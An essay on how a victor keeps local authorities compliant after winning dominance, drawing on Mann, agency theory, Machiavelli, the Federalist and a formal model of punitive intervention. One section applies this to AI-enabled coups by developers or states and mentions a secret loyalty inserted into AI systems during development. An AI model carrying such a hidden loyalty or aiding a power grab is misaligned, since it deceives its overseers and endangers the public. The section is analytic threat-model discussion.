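# Holding control over a society of many local authorities after winning dominance

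## What holding control over local authorities means

Holding control over a society means keeping the people and bodies that run its daily affairs compliant over time, including through crises and changes of ruler. Almost every victor faces this problem. A conqueror, revolutionary party or coup leader takes the capital and finds provincial governors, judges, police chiefs, company directors, bishops and clan heads still in their posts. The victor did not choose most of these people and does not know them, but needs them to keep collecting taxes and settling quarrels under new orders. Historians of empire, political scientists who study dictatorships and economists who study firms have all worked on versions of this problem.

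The victor already has dominance, meaning that no existing rival or coalition can defeat it in open conflict. But people who obey today may form a coalition next year, and officials can thwart a ruler without open conflict. A police chief who would lose any battle can still leave warrants unserved, and a tax collector can falsely report a bad harvest. Troops are of little use against a false harvest report until somebody finds out that it is false, and the collector is usually the person best placed to know.

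The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things a ruling elite can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen of *Alice*, who could have someone in front of her beheaded but had trouble reaching people once they were out of her sight. Chinese emperors had almost unlimited despotic power but rather little infrastructural power. On Mann's account, no state before about 1850 could assess and tax incomes at source without the help of the taxpayer's neighbours or kin.

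Dominance brings despotic power at once, but infrastructural power requires clerks, roads and records, which other people usually have at the moment of victory. Mann adds that literacy, coinage and fast communication never belonged to states alone. For example, a governor who receives the ruler's orders by telegraph can use the same line to send messages to his friends.

Many rulers had little reach, as their staff numbers suggest. In *Empires, Bureaucracy and the Paradox of Power*, Crooks and Parsons compare Song China, which had more than 30,000 officials and perhaps 200,000 clerks below them, with a medieval German empire that had only dozens of officials. People outside the German emperor's staff therefore settled nearly all disputes.

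### The people in between

A local authority is a person or body that has its own followers, revenue, information or force and does not owe its standing to the ruler. A parish priest is a small example, since his congregation would keep coming if he and the mayor fell out. An intermediary is anyone through whom the ruler governs, like the shift manager in a shop whose owner lives abroad. Intermediaries can be surviving local authorities or appointed officials.

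Under direct rule, a ruler governs through officials whom the ruler appoints, pays and can dismiss. Indirect rule leaves local authorities in charge of daily government in return for their compliance. A supermarket chain that puts a salaried manager in every branch is using direct rule. Franchising is closer to indirect rule, because the chain lets each shopkeeper run the shop in return for a fee and a promise to follow the brand's rules.

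Most real arrangements fall between direct and indirect rule. *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (Gerring and colleagues, 2011) therefore treats them as ends of a continuum, along which the stronger party delegates more or less authority to the weaker. *Indirect rule and varieties of governance* (Naseemullah and Staniland, 2016) identifies three positions on this continuum, using British India and its successor states. Under suzerain rule, a prince keeps his own laws and runs his internal affairs while owing allegiance to the empire. Under hybrid rule, the state and local leaders openly share authority and armed force under special laws, as on the Afghan frontier, where British political agents worked alongside tribal leaders. De jure rule looks like direct rule on paper, with ordinary law and ordinary courts, but in practice landlords or strongmen do the coercing, sometimes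 with private jails.

A single continuum is still a crude measure. Lawrence (2016), in *Colonial Approaches to Governance in the Periphery*, objects that a chief might have wide discretion in one domain, such as policing, and very little in another, such as tax, and that a colonial administration could dismiss a chief who had seemed powerful the year before. Some chiefs had no power before their appointment. In south-eastern Nigeria, the British found no centralised kingdoms to work through, so they appointed "warrant chiefs". Their main source of power, according to the African Economic History Network's *Continuity or Change?*, was the colonial decree that made them chiefs. By the definitions above, a warrant chief was at first an intermediary and not a local authority, however traditional the title sounds. An arrangement's place on the continuum is therefore a rough average of the answers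 to several questions: who appointed the local leader, who can remove him, who keeps the money, and whom the armed men obey.

### What delegation costs

A ruler who governs through intermediaries is a principal, someone who delegates a task. Each intermediary is an agent, who carries out the task but has interests of its own. A householder and the builder who redoes her kitchen have the same relationship. Moral hazard is the agent's temptation to shirk or cheat when the principal cannot see what it does, as when the builder fits cheap pipe behind the tiles. Agency cost is what the principal loses by delegating: pay above the market rate, monitoring, punishment and undetected cheating. For the householder, it is the surveyor's fee plus the cost of the leak the surveyor missed.

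Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, worked out the idea for shareholders and managers, and wrote the cost as a sum:

agency cost = monitoring by the principal + bonding by the agent + residual loss

Jensen and Meckling define monitoring broadly enough to include pay schemes and operating rules as well as inspection, so a salary high enough to make a governor fear dismissal counts as monitoring. Bonding is what the agent gives up to guarantee good behaviour, as when a chief sends his son to grow up at the ruler's court. Residual loss is the money value of the remaining gap between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best. Jensen and Meckling note that the problem recurs at every level of an organisation. The inspector the ruler sends to watch the governor is also an agent, and the governor may have more to offer him than the ruler does.

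Courts and police enforce contracts between shareholders and managers, but nobody enforces a bargain between a dominant ruler and a province. Such bargains are therefore subject to the commitment problem, which is a party's inability to bind itself to a promise or threat that it will later prefer not to carry out. Parents have this problem when they threaten to cancel a holiday that they want as much as the children do.

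The problem affects both a ruler's threats and promises. The ruler may threaten to sack a governor, but the governor can work out that his removal would stop the province's taxes. The ruler may also promise a chief autonomy and later want it back. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* describes a case of this kind, involving armed groups and customary chiefs in eastern Congo. The groups ruled through village chiefs while the chiefs had more power over the villagers than the groups did. The chiefs' efforts made the groups more legitimate, and the groups then collected more of the taxes themselves and took over the administration of justice. A chief who expects this has good reason to help the group less.

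All this concerns the ruler's dealings with one agent at a time. In coordinated resistance, so many local authorities disobey or revolt at once that the ruler cannot deal with them one by one. A landlord can evict one tenant who withholds rent more easily than a whole building of tenants who do.

### Rule through, replace or destroy

A ruler who finds a local authority still in place can rule through it, replace it or destroy it. These options are similar, but not identical, to the three ways Machiavelli gave for holding conquered cities.

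Ruling through a local authority saves staff, but the ruler loses whatever that authority keeps or hides. It also leaves in place somebody with the means to resist later. Naseemullah and Staniland give figures from British India that allow a rough comparison with direct rule. The state taxed cultivators individually in the Madras Presidency, but in the United Provinces it taxed landlords, who taxed the cultivators. In 1910–11 the two raised similar sums, 64.9 and 67 million rupees, from roughly equal areas of farmland. But officials in Madras used 1.8 million "coercive processes" (official actions to recover unpaid revenue), against 216,000 in the United Provinces. That is one for every 36 rupees raised in Madras and one for every 310 in the United Provinces.

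On those numbers, landlords may have been a bargain for the treasury, but the count covers only what the state did. It leaves out the rent the landlords kept and whatever they did to their tenants to raise the money.

A ruler who replaces local authorities has to pay salaried officials to do their work. Lawrence quotes the French statesman Jules Ferry, who told the Chamber of Deputies in 1884 that keeping the Bey of Tunis on his throne spared France from installing its own administration and spared the French budget a heavy burden. The political damage from replacement can be worse than the expense. Crooks and Parsons argue that expanding a bureaucracy can destabilise an empire, because the attempt to rule directly alienates the elites whose compliance made imperial rule possible. Replacement also leaves the agency problem unsolved, since an appointed official is still an agent, and a new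 one will at first know less about the district than the man he replaced.

A ruler who destroys a local authority has to fight it, and then loses the work it used to do. If the ruler abolishes a court and doesn't replace it, people will still have boundary disputes and will take them to someone else. The prospect of fighting can be enough on its own to deter a ruler. The British fought four wars against the kingdom of Mysore and took much of its land, but they kept a smaller princely state instead of annexing all of it because they expected another conflict to be expensive.

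Rulers also change how they control local authorities. Pakistan absorbed the princely states of Dir, Chitral and Swat first as specially administered tribal areas and then, in 1969, as ordinary districts.

### Four measures of success

Whether any of these options works depends on how one measures success. Studies use at least four measures, which are easy to confuse: how long the ruler lasts, how long the regime lasts, how fully people obey orders, and how many resources control takes.

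Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, deal with the first two. They define a regime by the basic rules, formal or informal, that decide which group supplies the leaders and who can constrain them. When assassins killed President Sadat of Egypt, for example, Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, took over and the regime continued. In the paper's data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, only about 45 percent of leadership changes brought the regime down. Geddes, Wright and Frantz therefore estimate that a researcher who treats the fall of a leader as the fall of the regime will underestimate the stability of autocracies by about half.

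The opposite error is to count only transitions to democracy. More than half of the autocratic regimes that break down give way to another autocracy, so this error makes them seem to last twice as long as they do. Geddes and colleagues find a version of it in well-regarded work by Adam Przeworski and his coauthors, who concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Their data tracked unbroken spells of autocracy, so they had shown only that crises do not make democratisation more likely.

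Neither sort of duration measures obedience. A ruler can survive for decades by asking for very little, so a fair measure of obedience includes how much the ruler ordered as well as how much people did. Crooks and Parsons warn against calling an empire a failure because it did not penetrate society deeply, when it may never have tried to. Mann suggests that harsh regimes may even do worse on obedience, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union mobilised their societies less fully in the Second World War than Britain did. He qualifies this trade-off between harshness and mobilisation with "probably", and three countries that differed in so many other ways can't settle whether it exists. Coercion can also vary widely for a similar result, as in the earlier example of Madras and the United Provinces, whose systems had nearly the same yield but an eightfold difference in official coercion.

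French Algeria shows how different measures of control can give opposite results. In 1830 King Charles X sent 37,000 men across the Mediterranean in the hope of a quick and prestigious victory. They took Algiers, but within weeks the July Revolution overthrew both the king and his regime. France stayed for 130 years. The enterprise failed almost at once as a way to keep the ruler or his regime in power, but it was a long success as a hold on territory, though one that benefited Charles's enemies and their successors. The length of French rule doesn't show how far Algerians obeyed or what it took to make them obey.

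### Centralised in what respect?

The question of whether centralised societies are easier to hold is similarly loose, because "centralised" can mean three things, and a society can score high on one and low on another. Administrative centralisation is how many decisions officials at the centre take or can overrule. Concentration of force is about who commands the armed men, and concentration of revenue is about who collects the money and who keeps it.

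Mann's two dimensions give four types of state. Feudal states were weak on both and relied on magnates, clergy and towns, who supplied and controlled the means of governing. Imperial states, such as Rome or Persia, had their own agents but needed help from other powerful groups to reach far into society. Modern capitalist democracies, which he calls bureaucratic, reach everybody but take their goals from groups outside the state. Authoritarian states combine wide reach with despotic power.

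The South Asian cases distinguish two kinds of partial control. Under de jure rule, the central government formally controlled law and administration, but local men held the force and collected the revenue. In parts of India's north-east, the centre sends security forces but doesn't tax effectively or provide many services. A conqueror who took over the first kind of society would inherit formal offices but not control of the many armed men outside them. In the second kind, the conqueror would inherit garrisons with little capacity to tax or provide services.

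### An AI developer and a state as would-be rulers

The same vocabulary applies to actors that might win dominance with the help of artificial intelligence. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power, begins by observing that even dictators today rely on others to stay in power. It names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, distinguishes three routes: an existing army is subverted, elected leaders dismantle checks on their power, or a private group builds AI-controlled forces of its own.

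A head of state would start with an army, a tax office, courts, a legal title, and thousands of officials with habits and interests of their own. A developer would start with AI systems that might do some of those officials' work, but without police, a tax base or any customary claim to obedience, so it would have to win over the existing local authorities or build substitutes for them. The AI systems would also be agents, and Wiblin mentions the possibility that someone inserts a secret loyalty during development, which would give the agent a second principal that the first doesn't know about.

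### What each kind of evidence can show

Political theory proposes mechanisms, usually illustrated with cases that the theorist picked because they fit. A formal model can prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, for example that a ruler will tolerate some cheating, but not how often those assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments test whether people respond to the incentives in these models, but only for small sums and over an hour or two. Field and natural experiments come closer to measuring cause and effect under real authorities, though each covers only one place.

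Historical cases offer long durations and real stakes, but rulers chose where to rule directly. In Orissa in 1935, the districts under British administration owed an average of 389 rupees of land revenue per square mile, and the princely territories owed 157. Naseemullah and Staniland read the low revenue as a cause of indirect rule, not a result of it, because the British left the princes in place where the land promised too little revenue to repay the cost of administering it. Crooks and Parsons point out that the surviving records also favour the conqueror's view, recent centuries and the temperate West. Modern occupations left fuller records, but there are few of them, and many of the occupiers meant to leave.

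Tests on current AI systems can show how a system behaves when someone gives it a task and a reason to cheat. No one has yet been able to observe how a provincial governor would behave towards a ruler who commands a million governors.

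## Machiavelli's argument and the federalist answer

The best-known argument about which societies are easy to hold is Machiavelli's in *The Prince*. He wrote the book in 1513, the year after the Medici retook Florence and dismissed him from his government post. In chapter 4 he asks why Alexander the Great's successors were able to keep the Persian empire. Alexander had conquered it in a few years and died when he had hardly occupied it, so one would expect the whole of Asia to have revolted. Instead, his successors' only difficulties came from their own ambitions.

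### Easy to take or easy to hold

Machiavelli's answer is that there are two kinds of kingdom. In one, a prince governs through servants who hold office by his favour. In the other, he governs alongside barons who inherit their position and have subjects of their own who are naturally attached to them. His contemporary examples were the Ottoman sultan, whom he calls the Turk, and the king of France. The sultan divided his realm into districts and sent out administrators, whom he moved or recalled as he pleased. The French king lived among old noble families whose privileges he could not take away without endangering himself. By the definitions used earlier, the sultan's administrators were only intermediaries, while the French barons were local authorities.

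An invader of the Turkish kingdom finds nobody to invite him in. The sultan's officials owe the sultan everything, so they are hard to corrupt, and a corrupted official would bring no followers, because people obey him only as the sultan's man. The invader must therefore expect to fight the sultan's whole army. France is easier to enter because some discontented baron will always help him in.

Once conquered, however, the sultan's state is easier to hold than France. If the sultan has been beaten too badly to raise another army, the invader has only the ruling family to fear, and once he kills them, nobody else has any influence with the people. Killing the French royal family would achieve much less, because the nobles would remain to lead revolts. The conqueror could neither satisfy them all nor exterminate them, so he would lose the country as soon as they had a good opportunity to rebel.

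The barons who helped him would be a problem too. In chapter 3 Machiavelli explains that a conqueror cannot give his helpers everything they hoped for, and cannot treat them harshly either, because he is in their debt. Louis XII of France took Milan easily because the inhabitants opened the gates to him, and he lost it almost immediately when they found they were no better off.

Both halves of the argument depend on the fact that each baron's followers obey him and not the king. A baron can bring his followers over to an invader and later lead them against the invader.

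Machiavelli classes the Persia of King Darius with the Turks. Alexander had to defeat Darius completely, but held the country securely once Darius was dead. Spain, France and Greece, by contrast, had contained many principalities and kept rebelling against the Romans. Machiavelli thinks Rome's hold on these provinces became secure only when, after long Roman rule, people forgot the old principalities. If so, a kingdom of barons is hard to hold only for a time, though he doesn't say how long.

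Chapter 3 has advice for a conqueror on getting through that time. He should live in the new province, where he can see disorders as they start. Failing that, he should plant colonies at a few key places. Colonies cost little and injure only the people whose land the settlers take, who end up too poor and scattered to do any harm. A garrison would use up the province's revenue and make an enemy of everyone who had to put up with the soldiers. The conqueror should also befriend the weaker powers nearby without letting them grow, and bring down the strong ones.

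### Cities with their own laws

In Chapter 5, Machiavelli lists three ways to hold places that are used to governing themselves. The conqueror can ruin the city, live there, or let it keep its laws while taking tribute and setting up a government of a few citizens who will keep it friendly. These few have a strong reason to be loyal, because they could not survive without his protection. Machiavelli calls rule through a city's own citizens the easiest way to hold it, if the conqueror wants to preserve it.

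He then argues that this method is unsafe. The Spartans set up governments of this sort in Athens and Thebes and lost both cities. The Romans kept Capua, Carthage and Numantia by destroying them. In Greece, the Romans first left the cities free under their own laws, but this failed and they destroyed many of them. According to Machiavelli, rebels in a free city can always appeal to the name of liberty and to their old institutions, which neither time nor good treatment will make people forget. He points out that Pisa rose against Florence after a century of Florentine rule.

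A city that has lived under a prince is much easier to hold. Its people are used to obeying, but once the prince's family is dead they can't agree on a new ruler from among themselves, so they are slow to take up arms.

This danger differs from the one in chapter 4. A baron is one man, whom a conqueror can arrest or bribe. The citizens of a free city share a memory of how they used to govern themselves, so they can start again with new leaders if the conqueror removes the old ones. Machiavelli sees no way to erase that memory except to disperse the people, though a conqueror who lives among them may contain it. On this argument, ruining the city may be the surest method, but it costs the conqueror the city's tribute.

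The two chapters are also hard to reconcile. Chapter 4 lists Greece among the provinces where the memory of the old principalities died out, but chapter 5 treats it as a land of free cities, whose people supposedly never forget. Machiavelli may have thought that Rome erased the memory by destroying the cities, but he doesn't say so. If he did think this, the passage of time mattered less to Rome's security than chapter 4 suggests.

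### Loyalty, bribes and replacement

Machiavelli's argument about France relies on three unstated assumptions: barons keep their followers' loyalty, the conqueror cannot buy off every baron, and he cannot quickly replace them. There are historical exceptions to each.

In *The Federalist 17*, the American statesman Alexander Hamilton (1787) wrote that medieval barons usually won their contests with kings. Where a king did prevail, Hamilton thought it was chiefly because the barons had tyrannised their own dependents, who then sided with the king. He contrasted this with Scotland, where clan ties bound nobles and followers almost like kin, and the nobles remained too strong for the king until the union with England.

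Machiavelli describes a similar case in chapter 7. Cesare Borgia, the son of Pope Alexander VI, conquered the Romagna in northern Italy from weak lords who had robbed their subjects more than they governed them. He sent in a cruel and able governor, who quickly restored order. Borgia then set up a civil court where each city had its own advocate. By Machiavelli's account, the inhabitants began to feel the benefit of Borgia's rule, and he gained their favour.

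A baron's court may have helped him keep his following. Hamilton thought the ordinary administration of justice did more than anything else to attach people to a government, because they constantly see it at work and it protects their lives and property. If he was right, a ruler who takes over a baron's courts can also take some of his following. The armed groups in eastern Congo did something close to this to the village chiefs.

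Borgia also tested the assumption about bribes. Two noble houses, the Orsini and the Colonna, had gentlemen in Rome who supported them. Borgia gave these gentlemen large pensions, along with commands and offices that suited their rank, and within a few months they had switched their loyalty to him. The heads of the two houses then had fewer supporters to offer anyone who bribed them.

The Orsini leaders saw that Borgia's rise meant their ruin and called a meeting at Magione, near Perugia. A rebellion in Urbino and riots in the Romagna followed, and Borgia needed French help to survive. His bribes had worked on the men who received them, but they had also helped to provoke this revolt by the others. He then made peace with the Orsini, sent them robes, money and horses, and lured them to Sinigaglia, where he seized them. His success was short-lived. He had gained his state through his father's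 position, and Machiavelli says he lost it the same way.

The Norman conquest of England is the best exception to the assumption about replacement. William the Conqueror's officials compiled Domesday Book in 1086, twenty years after his victory at Hastings. It records who held land in most of England before the conquest and at the time of the survey. It covers about 29,000 properties, but many landholders share the same few names, so historians have struggled to tell them apart. Baxter and Lewis (2019), in *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society*, built a database that assigns the properties to particular people and grades how certain many of the matches are. They describe their totals as provisional.

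In 1066, 47 people, including the king, held 45 percent of the landed wealth. By 1086, people who had lived in England before the conquest held about 8 percent. Baxter and Lewis count some 1,600 of these survivors, most of them with very little. Over a third of their remaining land, by value, belonged to fifteen members of the clergy and religious houses, such as the bishop of Worcester and the abbess of Barking. The king's share of the land rose from 12 percent to more than 20 percent.

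Machiavelli thought that a conqueror could not exterminate a whole nobility. William did not kill all the English nobles, but he took nearly all of their land, which achieved the same end. It probably helped that land ownership was so concentrated that dispossessing several dozen people changed who controlled nearly half the country. It probably also helped that William had brought armed followers who wanted estates. A conqueror facing ten thousand equally powerful village heads, with no followers to replace them, would have found this harder.

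Historians disagree about how far William controlled the redistribution of land. Frank Stenton, a leading historian of the period, believed that the king was in control and that his ministers followed his plan. Robin Fleming, a later historian, described the redistribution as partly a kleptocracy, in which the newcomers added to the king's grants by theft and intimidation. If Fleming is right, William had a large agency problem, with his followers serving themselves rather than him, even as he got rid of the old elite.

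Replacement also gave England a new set of barons. In 1086 the king and fifteen great lords controlled almost half of the land by value, counting the estates of lesser men who held land under them. But under William's new terms, all land was held directly or indirectly from the king, and when a great lord died, his estates went back under royal control until his heir had negotiated for them. Baxter and Lewis report that under Henry I, William's son, payments of this general kind made up about a third of the king's income. The new families still became entrenched like the old ones, and in 1215 a later generation of barons forced Magna Carta on King John.

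### When the servants become barons

The wars among Alexander's generals raise a problem for the other half of the theory, that a kingdom of servants is easy to hold. Machiavelli admits that the generals fought but says they could have enjoyed the empire in peace if they had stayed united, which is a large condition. Alexander's commanders owed their positions to him, as the sultan's administrators did to the sultan, yet they fought one another for about forty years after his death in 323 BC. His son, born after he died, did not survive the struggle. Ptolemy, who had gone to Egypt as its governor, made himself king there and founded a dynasty that lasted almost three centuries.

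Whether Alexander's conquest succeeded depends on the measure. Macedonians went on ruling most of the territory for generations, which is what Machiavelli set out to explain. But Alexander's own family lost all of it within about fifteen years, and the Macedonians who had conquered Persia proved more dangerous to his heirs than the Persians did.

A governor who collects taxes and commands troops already has most of what a baron has. He remains a servant only while a living ruler can recall him and the other governors will enforce that ruler's orders. Machiavelli comes close to this point when he discusses the later Roman civil wars. The provinces no longer had princes of their own to follow, so each Roman commander could draw on the part of the empire where he had established his authority.

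### Barons as a safeguard

In *Spirit of the Laws*, the French political thinker Montesquieu (1748) considers the same facts from the side of people who want to stop a conqueror or a tyrant. He argues that a small republic falls to a foreign army, while a large one falls to corruption at home. A large republic creates very rich men and offices too powerful to trust to anyone, and eventually someone in such an office decides he would be happier as master of the country. Montesquieu's solution is a confederate republic, in which several small states agree to form a larger one while each keeps its own government.

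Montesquieu says that a man who tries to seize supreme power in such a confederation is unlikely to be equally influential in all the member states. If he becomes too powerful in one, the others will be alarmed. If he conquers some, the rest still have forces that he doesn't control, and can overpower him before he has established his rule.

Hamilton and James Madison developed this reasoning in the *Federalist* essays of 1787 and 1788, which urged New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Opponents feared that the new national government would absorb the states. Hamilton and Madison replied, in part, that the states could stop it. In the essay that discusses medieval kings, Hamilton compares the states to feudal baronies but says that state governments, unlike the barons, would usually have the people's goodwill.

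In *The Federalist 28*, Hamilton (1787) explains how local governments help people resist usurpers. He first imagines usurpers who seize power in a single state whose districts have no governments of their own. The citizens can only rush to arms "without concert, without system, without resource", and the usurpers, who have the forms of legal authority, can usually crush them early. This is easier in a small territory, where news of a rising reaches the usurpers sooner and their troops have a shorter march.

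Then he imagines the same attempt by the national government. The state legislatures are better informed than ordinary citizens and can see the danger coming. They already run a civil administration and have the people's confidence, so they can adopt a plan at once, write to one another and combine their forces. Distance now hinders the usurper. While his army is putting down one state, others can raise fresh troops, and when it leaves to deal with them, the first state can rise again.

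Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 46*, also argues that people would follow the states because state governments would hand out more jobs and deal with more of people's everyday concerns, and their officials would more often be friends or members of the same party. He cites the war with Britain as evidence. The Continental Congress was then about as active as he thought a national government could ever be, yet after the first enthusiasm people's loyalty went back to their own states.

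Madison expected much of the resistance to involve no fighting. People might refuse to cooperate with federal officers, the governor might show his disapproval, and the legislature might put obstacles in the way. In a large state this would seriously impede the federal government, and he doubted that it would want to face several neighbouring states that felt the same way.

Madison calculated that no country could keep more than about one percent of its people in a standing army. For the United States of his day, that meant 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers, who in a war would face a militia of nearly half a million, or between 17 and 20 militiamen for every regular. He also saw local government as an advantage. He thought it uncertain that the peoples of Europe could throw off their rulers with weapons alone, but he was sure that if they also had local governments of their own choosing, and militia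 officers appointed by those governments, they would quickly overturn every tyranny on the continent.

Machiavelli, Hamilton and Madison describe the same mechanism, in which a leader whom people already trust calls out armed men under officers they know. Machiavelli is advising the ruler who would have to put down the rising, while Hamilton and Madison are reassuring the people who might need it. Hamilton's citizens in a state without district governments are in much the same position as the sultan's subjects after his defeat, because they may be numerous but have nobody to follow.

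Each side also saw a drawback in the arrangement it preferred. Machiavelli wrote that the king of France had barons who might let an invader in, but that the sultan's more obedient realm would be lost for good after one bad defeat. Hamilton hoped the states would be strong enough to block the national government's abuses but not its legitimate authority. Montesquieu thought one advantage of confederation was that if the people of one member state revolt, the other states can put the revolt down. A ruler whom most member states accept can therefore use them to hold down the rest.

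### Would the neighbours help?

Madison and Machiavelli disagree mainly about what other local authorities do when the ruler moves against one of them. Madison expected that ambitious federal encroachments would be "signals of general alarm" and that every state government would join the common cause. Machiavelli expected nearly the reverse. When a powerful foreigner enters a province, he says, the weaker powers side with him because they envy the stronger ones, and he only has to keep them from growing too strong. He says Louis XII failed in Italy partly because the king abandoned small allies who were too afraid of their neighbours to leave him, and helped the Pope grow strong instead.

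Machiavelli and Madison could both be right about different situations. Madison describes a threat to all the states at once, which all of them can recognise, while Machiavelli's conqueror is careful never to pose such a threat. Hamilton and Madison believed that the states would notice even a gradual build-up of force. They may have been right, but a state may notice a danger to another state and still be unwilling to fight over it. Formal models can address how many authorities have to join before revolt is worth the risk.

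The American Civil War went partly as Hamilton and Madison had described. In 1861 the governments of the seceding states organised resistance in the way *The Federalist 28* set out, using legislatures, taxes and officers already in place, and they held out for four years. But only eleven states joined. Most of the others fought on the federal side, because their governments did not see the quarrel over slavery that frightened the southern governments as an attack on state government itself.

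### Arguing from examples

One good example is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. The Norman case shows that a conqueror can replace nearly a whole landed elite, and Borgia's pensions show that at least some noble followings could be bought. Examples can also reveal steps in a mechanism that a general statement leaves out. One such step was the meeting at Magione, where the Orsini worked out what was happening to them.

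Machiavelli's examples are much weaker evidence of how often something happens. He chose cases that fitted his theory, and he sometimes seems to have classified them by their outcomes. He says that Darius's government was similar to the Turk's, but he doesn't describe how Persian provinces were run. If the main reason for calling a kingdom Turkish is that its conqueror kept it, then no case can count against the theory. His claim about memory has the same weakness unless we can tell that a memory has faded by something other than the end of the rebellions.

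The examples in chapter 5 differ in more than the method of control. Sparta ruled through local oligarchies and failed, while Rome destroyed cities and succeeded, but Rome was also far more powerful and might have kept Athens by either method. Rome's rule of Greece is better evidence, because Rome tried leniency there first and destruction afterwards. Even so, Machiavelli's claim that Rome "did not lose" the cities it destroyed describes a modest achievement, since they no longer had the means to rebel.

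Statistical studies of how long rulers last can include the cases that a theorist leaves out. Domesday Book provides a nearly complete count of winners and losers, but for only one conquest. Hamilton and Madison had less evidence than either of these provides. They had no example of a national government trying to overthrow the American states. Their nearest precedent was the recent war against Britain, in which a French army and fleet helped the colonies fight a ruler across an ocean. Both men were also campaigning for the Constitution at the time.

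## Models of ruling through intermediaries

Machiavelli's sultan could recall any governor at will, but he could not tell whether a riot in a distant province was the governor's fault. Formal models can show how such ignorance harms a ruler. To build one, economists write down what each party can do, what it can see and what it wants. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no party would gain by changing only its own.

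### When the ruler cannot tell neglect from bad luck

Padró i Miquel and Yared's *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* models a government that relies on a local authority to prevent disturbances such as riots, border raids or tax evasion. This agent, perhaps a chief or a client king, is better at preventing them than the government is.

In each period, the ruler first publicly decides whether to intervene. If he doesn't, the agent secretly chooses between working hard to prevent trouble and doing nothing. Chance then determines the size of the disturbance. Large disturbances are more likely after neglect, but they can also follow effort, so a ruler who sees one can't tell whether the agent is to blame.

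If the ruler intervenes, his own forces take over suppressing unrest, and he chooses how much force to use. The lowest level of force in the model is whatever best suppresses unrest at the time, such as a curfew in the few neighbourhoods that tend to riot. He can also put the whole region under curfew, but a ruler who cared only about the present would never do so, because it harms both sides more and prevents hardly any additional riots.

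Padró i Miquel and Yared make two main assumptions about payoffs. First, the ruler and the agent both prefer honest effort by the agent to military intervention, and the ruler prefers it because it leads to less unrest. Second, the ruler would rather intervene than leave a negligent agent in charge.

If the two sides met only once, the agent would have no reason to work. The ruler would foresee this and take over with minimum force, which Padró i Miquel and Yared call direct control. Both would be worse off than if the agent had worked. When they meet repeatedly, the ruler can do better by making the agent's future depend on how quiet the province is now.

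### Punishing an agent who did nothing wrong

A simple illustration has only two outcomes, unrest and quiet. Suppose effort costs the agent 1 per period, and unrest follows effort 20 percent of the time and neglect 50 percent of the time. The agent values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 of the same payoff now, a number that economists call the discount factor. An agent who neglects his work saves 1 today but makes unrest, and any punishment for it, 30 percentage points more likely. He will therefore work only if

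0.9 × 0.3 × (loss of future value after unrest) ≥ 1

so the loss has to be at least 3.7.

An agent who always works will still have unrest one period in five, and a ruler who punishes all unrest will punish him each time. The ruler can work out that the agent is innocent, because he knows that the threat was large enough to make the agent work. But he has to punish anyway, since an agent who expected forgiveness would stop working.

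Interventions hurt the ruler too, so he wants to carry out as few as possible. A larger threat lets him intervene less often. If the agent stands to lose 7.4 instead of 3.7, the ruler can forgive half of all incidents, chosen at random, and the agent will still work.

A ruler may therefore send repeated punitive expeditions whether he is managing his intermediaries as well as anyone could or managing them badly. A historian can't tell which from the number of expeditions.

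### Why harsher interventions are shorter

The ruler has a commitment problem because he would like to threaten excessive force without having to use it. Once unrest has happened, using it hurts him and brings no immediate benefit. In the equilibrium that Padró i Miquel and Yared describe, he uses it anyway because otherwise the agent would permanently stop working and the ruler would have to govern the province directly.

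The agent works because he fears the next intervention, and the ruler carries out the intervention because he wants the agent to go back to work afterwards. But the ruler can always switch to permanent direct control with minimal force, so an intervention has to be worth at least as much to him as that. Harsher interventions leave the ruler worse off in each period they last, so they are credible only if they are shorter and cooperation resumes soon enough to make up for the loss.

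More force therefore makes each period of an intervention worse for the agent but also shortens the intervention. Padró i Miquel and Yared assume that force has diminishing returns, as when an army keeps shelling a town already in ruins. Beyond some point, the shorter duration matters more to the agent than the extra damage, so adding force makes the whole punishment milder.

Extending the example shows this. Suppose that each outbreak of unrest costs the ruler 10 and that unrest occurs in 40 percent of periods under direct control. An intervention with minimal force costs the agent 3 per period, and extra force that costs the ruler *x* per period raises the agent's cost to 3 + 2√*x*. Solving the model's equations with these invented numbers gives the following results.

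| Ruler's cost of extra force, per period | Damage to the agent, per period | Average length of an intervention | Share of unrest that triggers one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | permanent | 28% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 54 periods | 19% |
| 0.54 | 4.5 | 25 periods | 18% |
| 1 | 5 | 13.5 periods | 19% |
| 4 | 7 | 3 periods | 28% |

The best level of force is about 0.54, where the ruler intervenes least often. Using much more force is no better than using the minimum. At the best level, the ruler loses about 2.5 per period from unrest and interventions, measured from the start of a cooperative spell with later periods discounted. He would lose 4 under direct control and 2 with an agent who worked without any threats. The agency cost is thus about 0.5 per period, and governing through the agent saves the ruler 1.5 compared with direct control.

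If the ruler could commit himself in advance, he would make any intervention permanent. Padró i Miquel and Yared show that this could leave both sides better off at the outset. With such a severe threat, the ruler could forgive all but the largest disturbances, which are the strongest evidence of neglect. He would also promise to let an agent with a long quiet record do nothing for the rest of his life. The province would eventually have either a permanent military intervention or a permanently idle governor. Both are worse for the ruler than direct control, so without the power to commit he would break either promise when the time came. In this model, interventions end and recur because the ruler can't bind himself.

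A weakness of the model is that both sides would prefer to skip each intervention when it is due and go straight back to cooperation. If they could always agree to do so, the threat of intervention would not be credible. Padró i Miquel and Yared acknowledge that direct control is the only equilibrium that survives this kind of renegotiation. Rulers and governors do talk to each other, so a ruler who wants the benefits the model describes needs some reason to refuse to renegotiate.

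### Cheap force, pay and dismissal

If preventing unrest becomes harder for the agent, perhaps because it now means angering his own supporters, the ruler intervenes more harshly and more often. If force becomes easier for the ruler to use, he also intervenes more harshly, but less often, because the threat frightens the agent more. An actor who has just won dominance can probably use force easily, so on this account it should intervene rarely but brutally.

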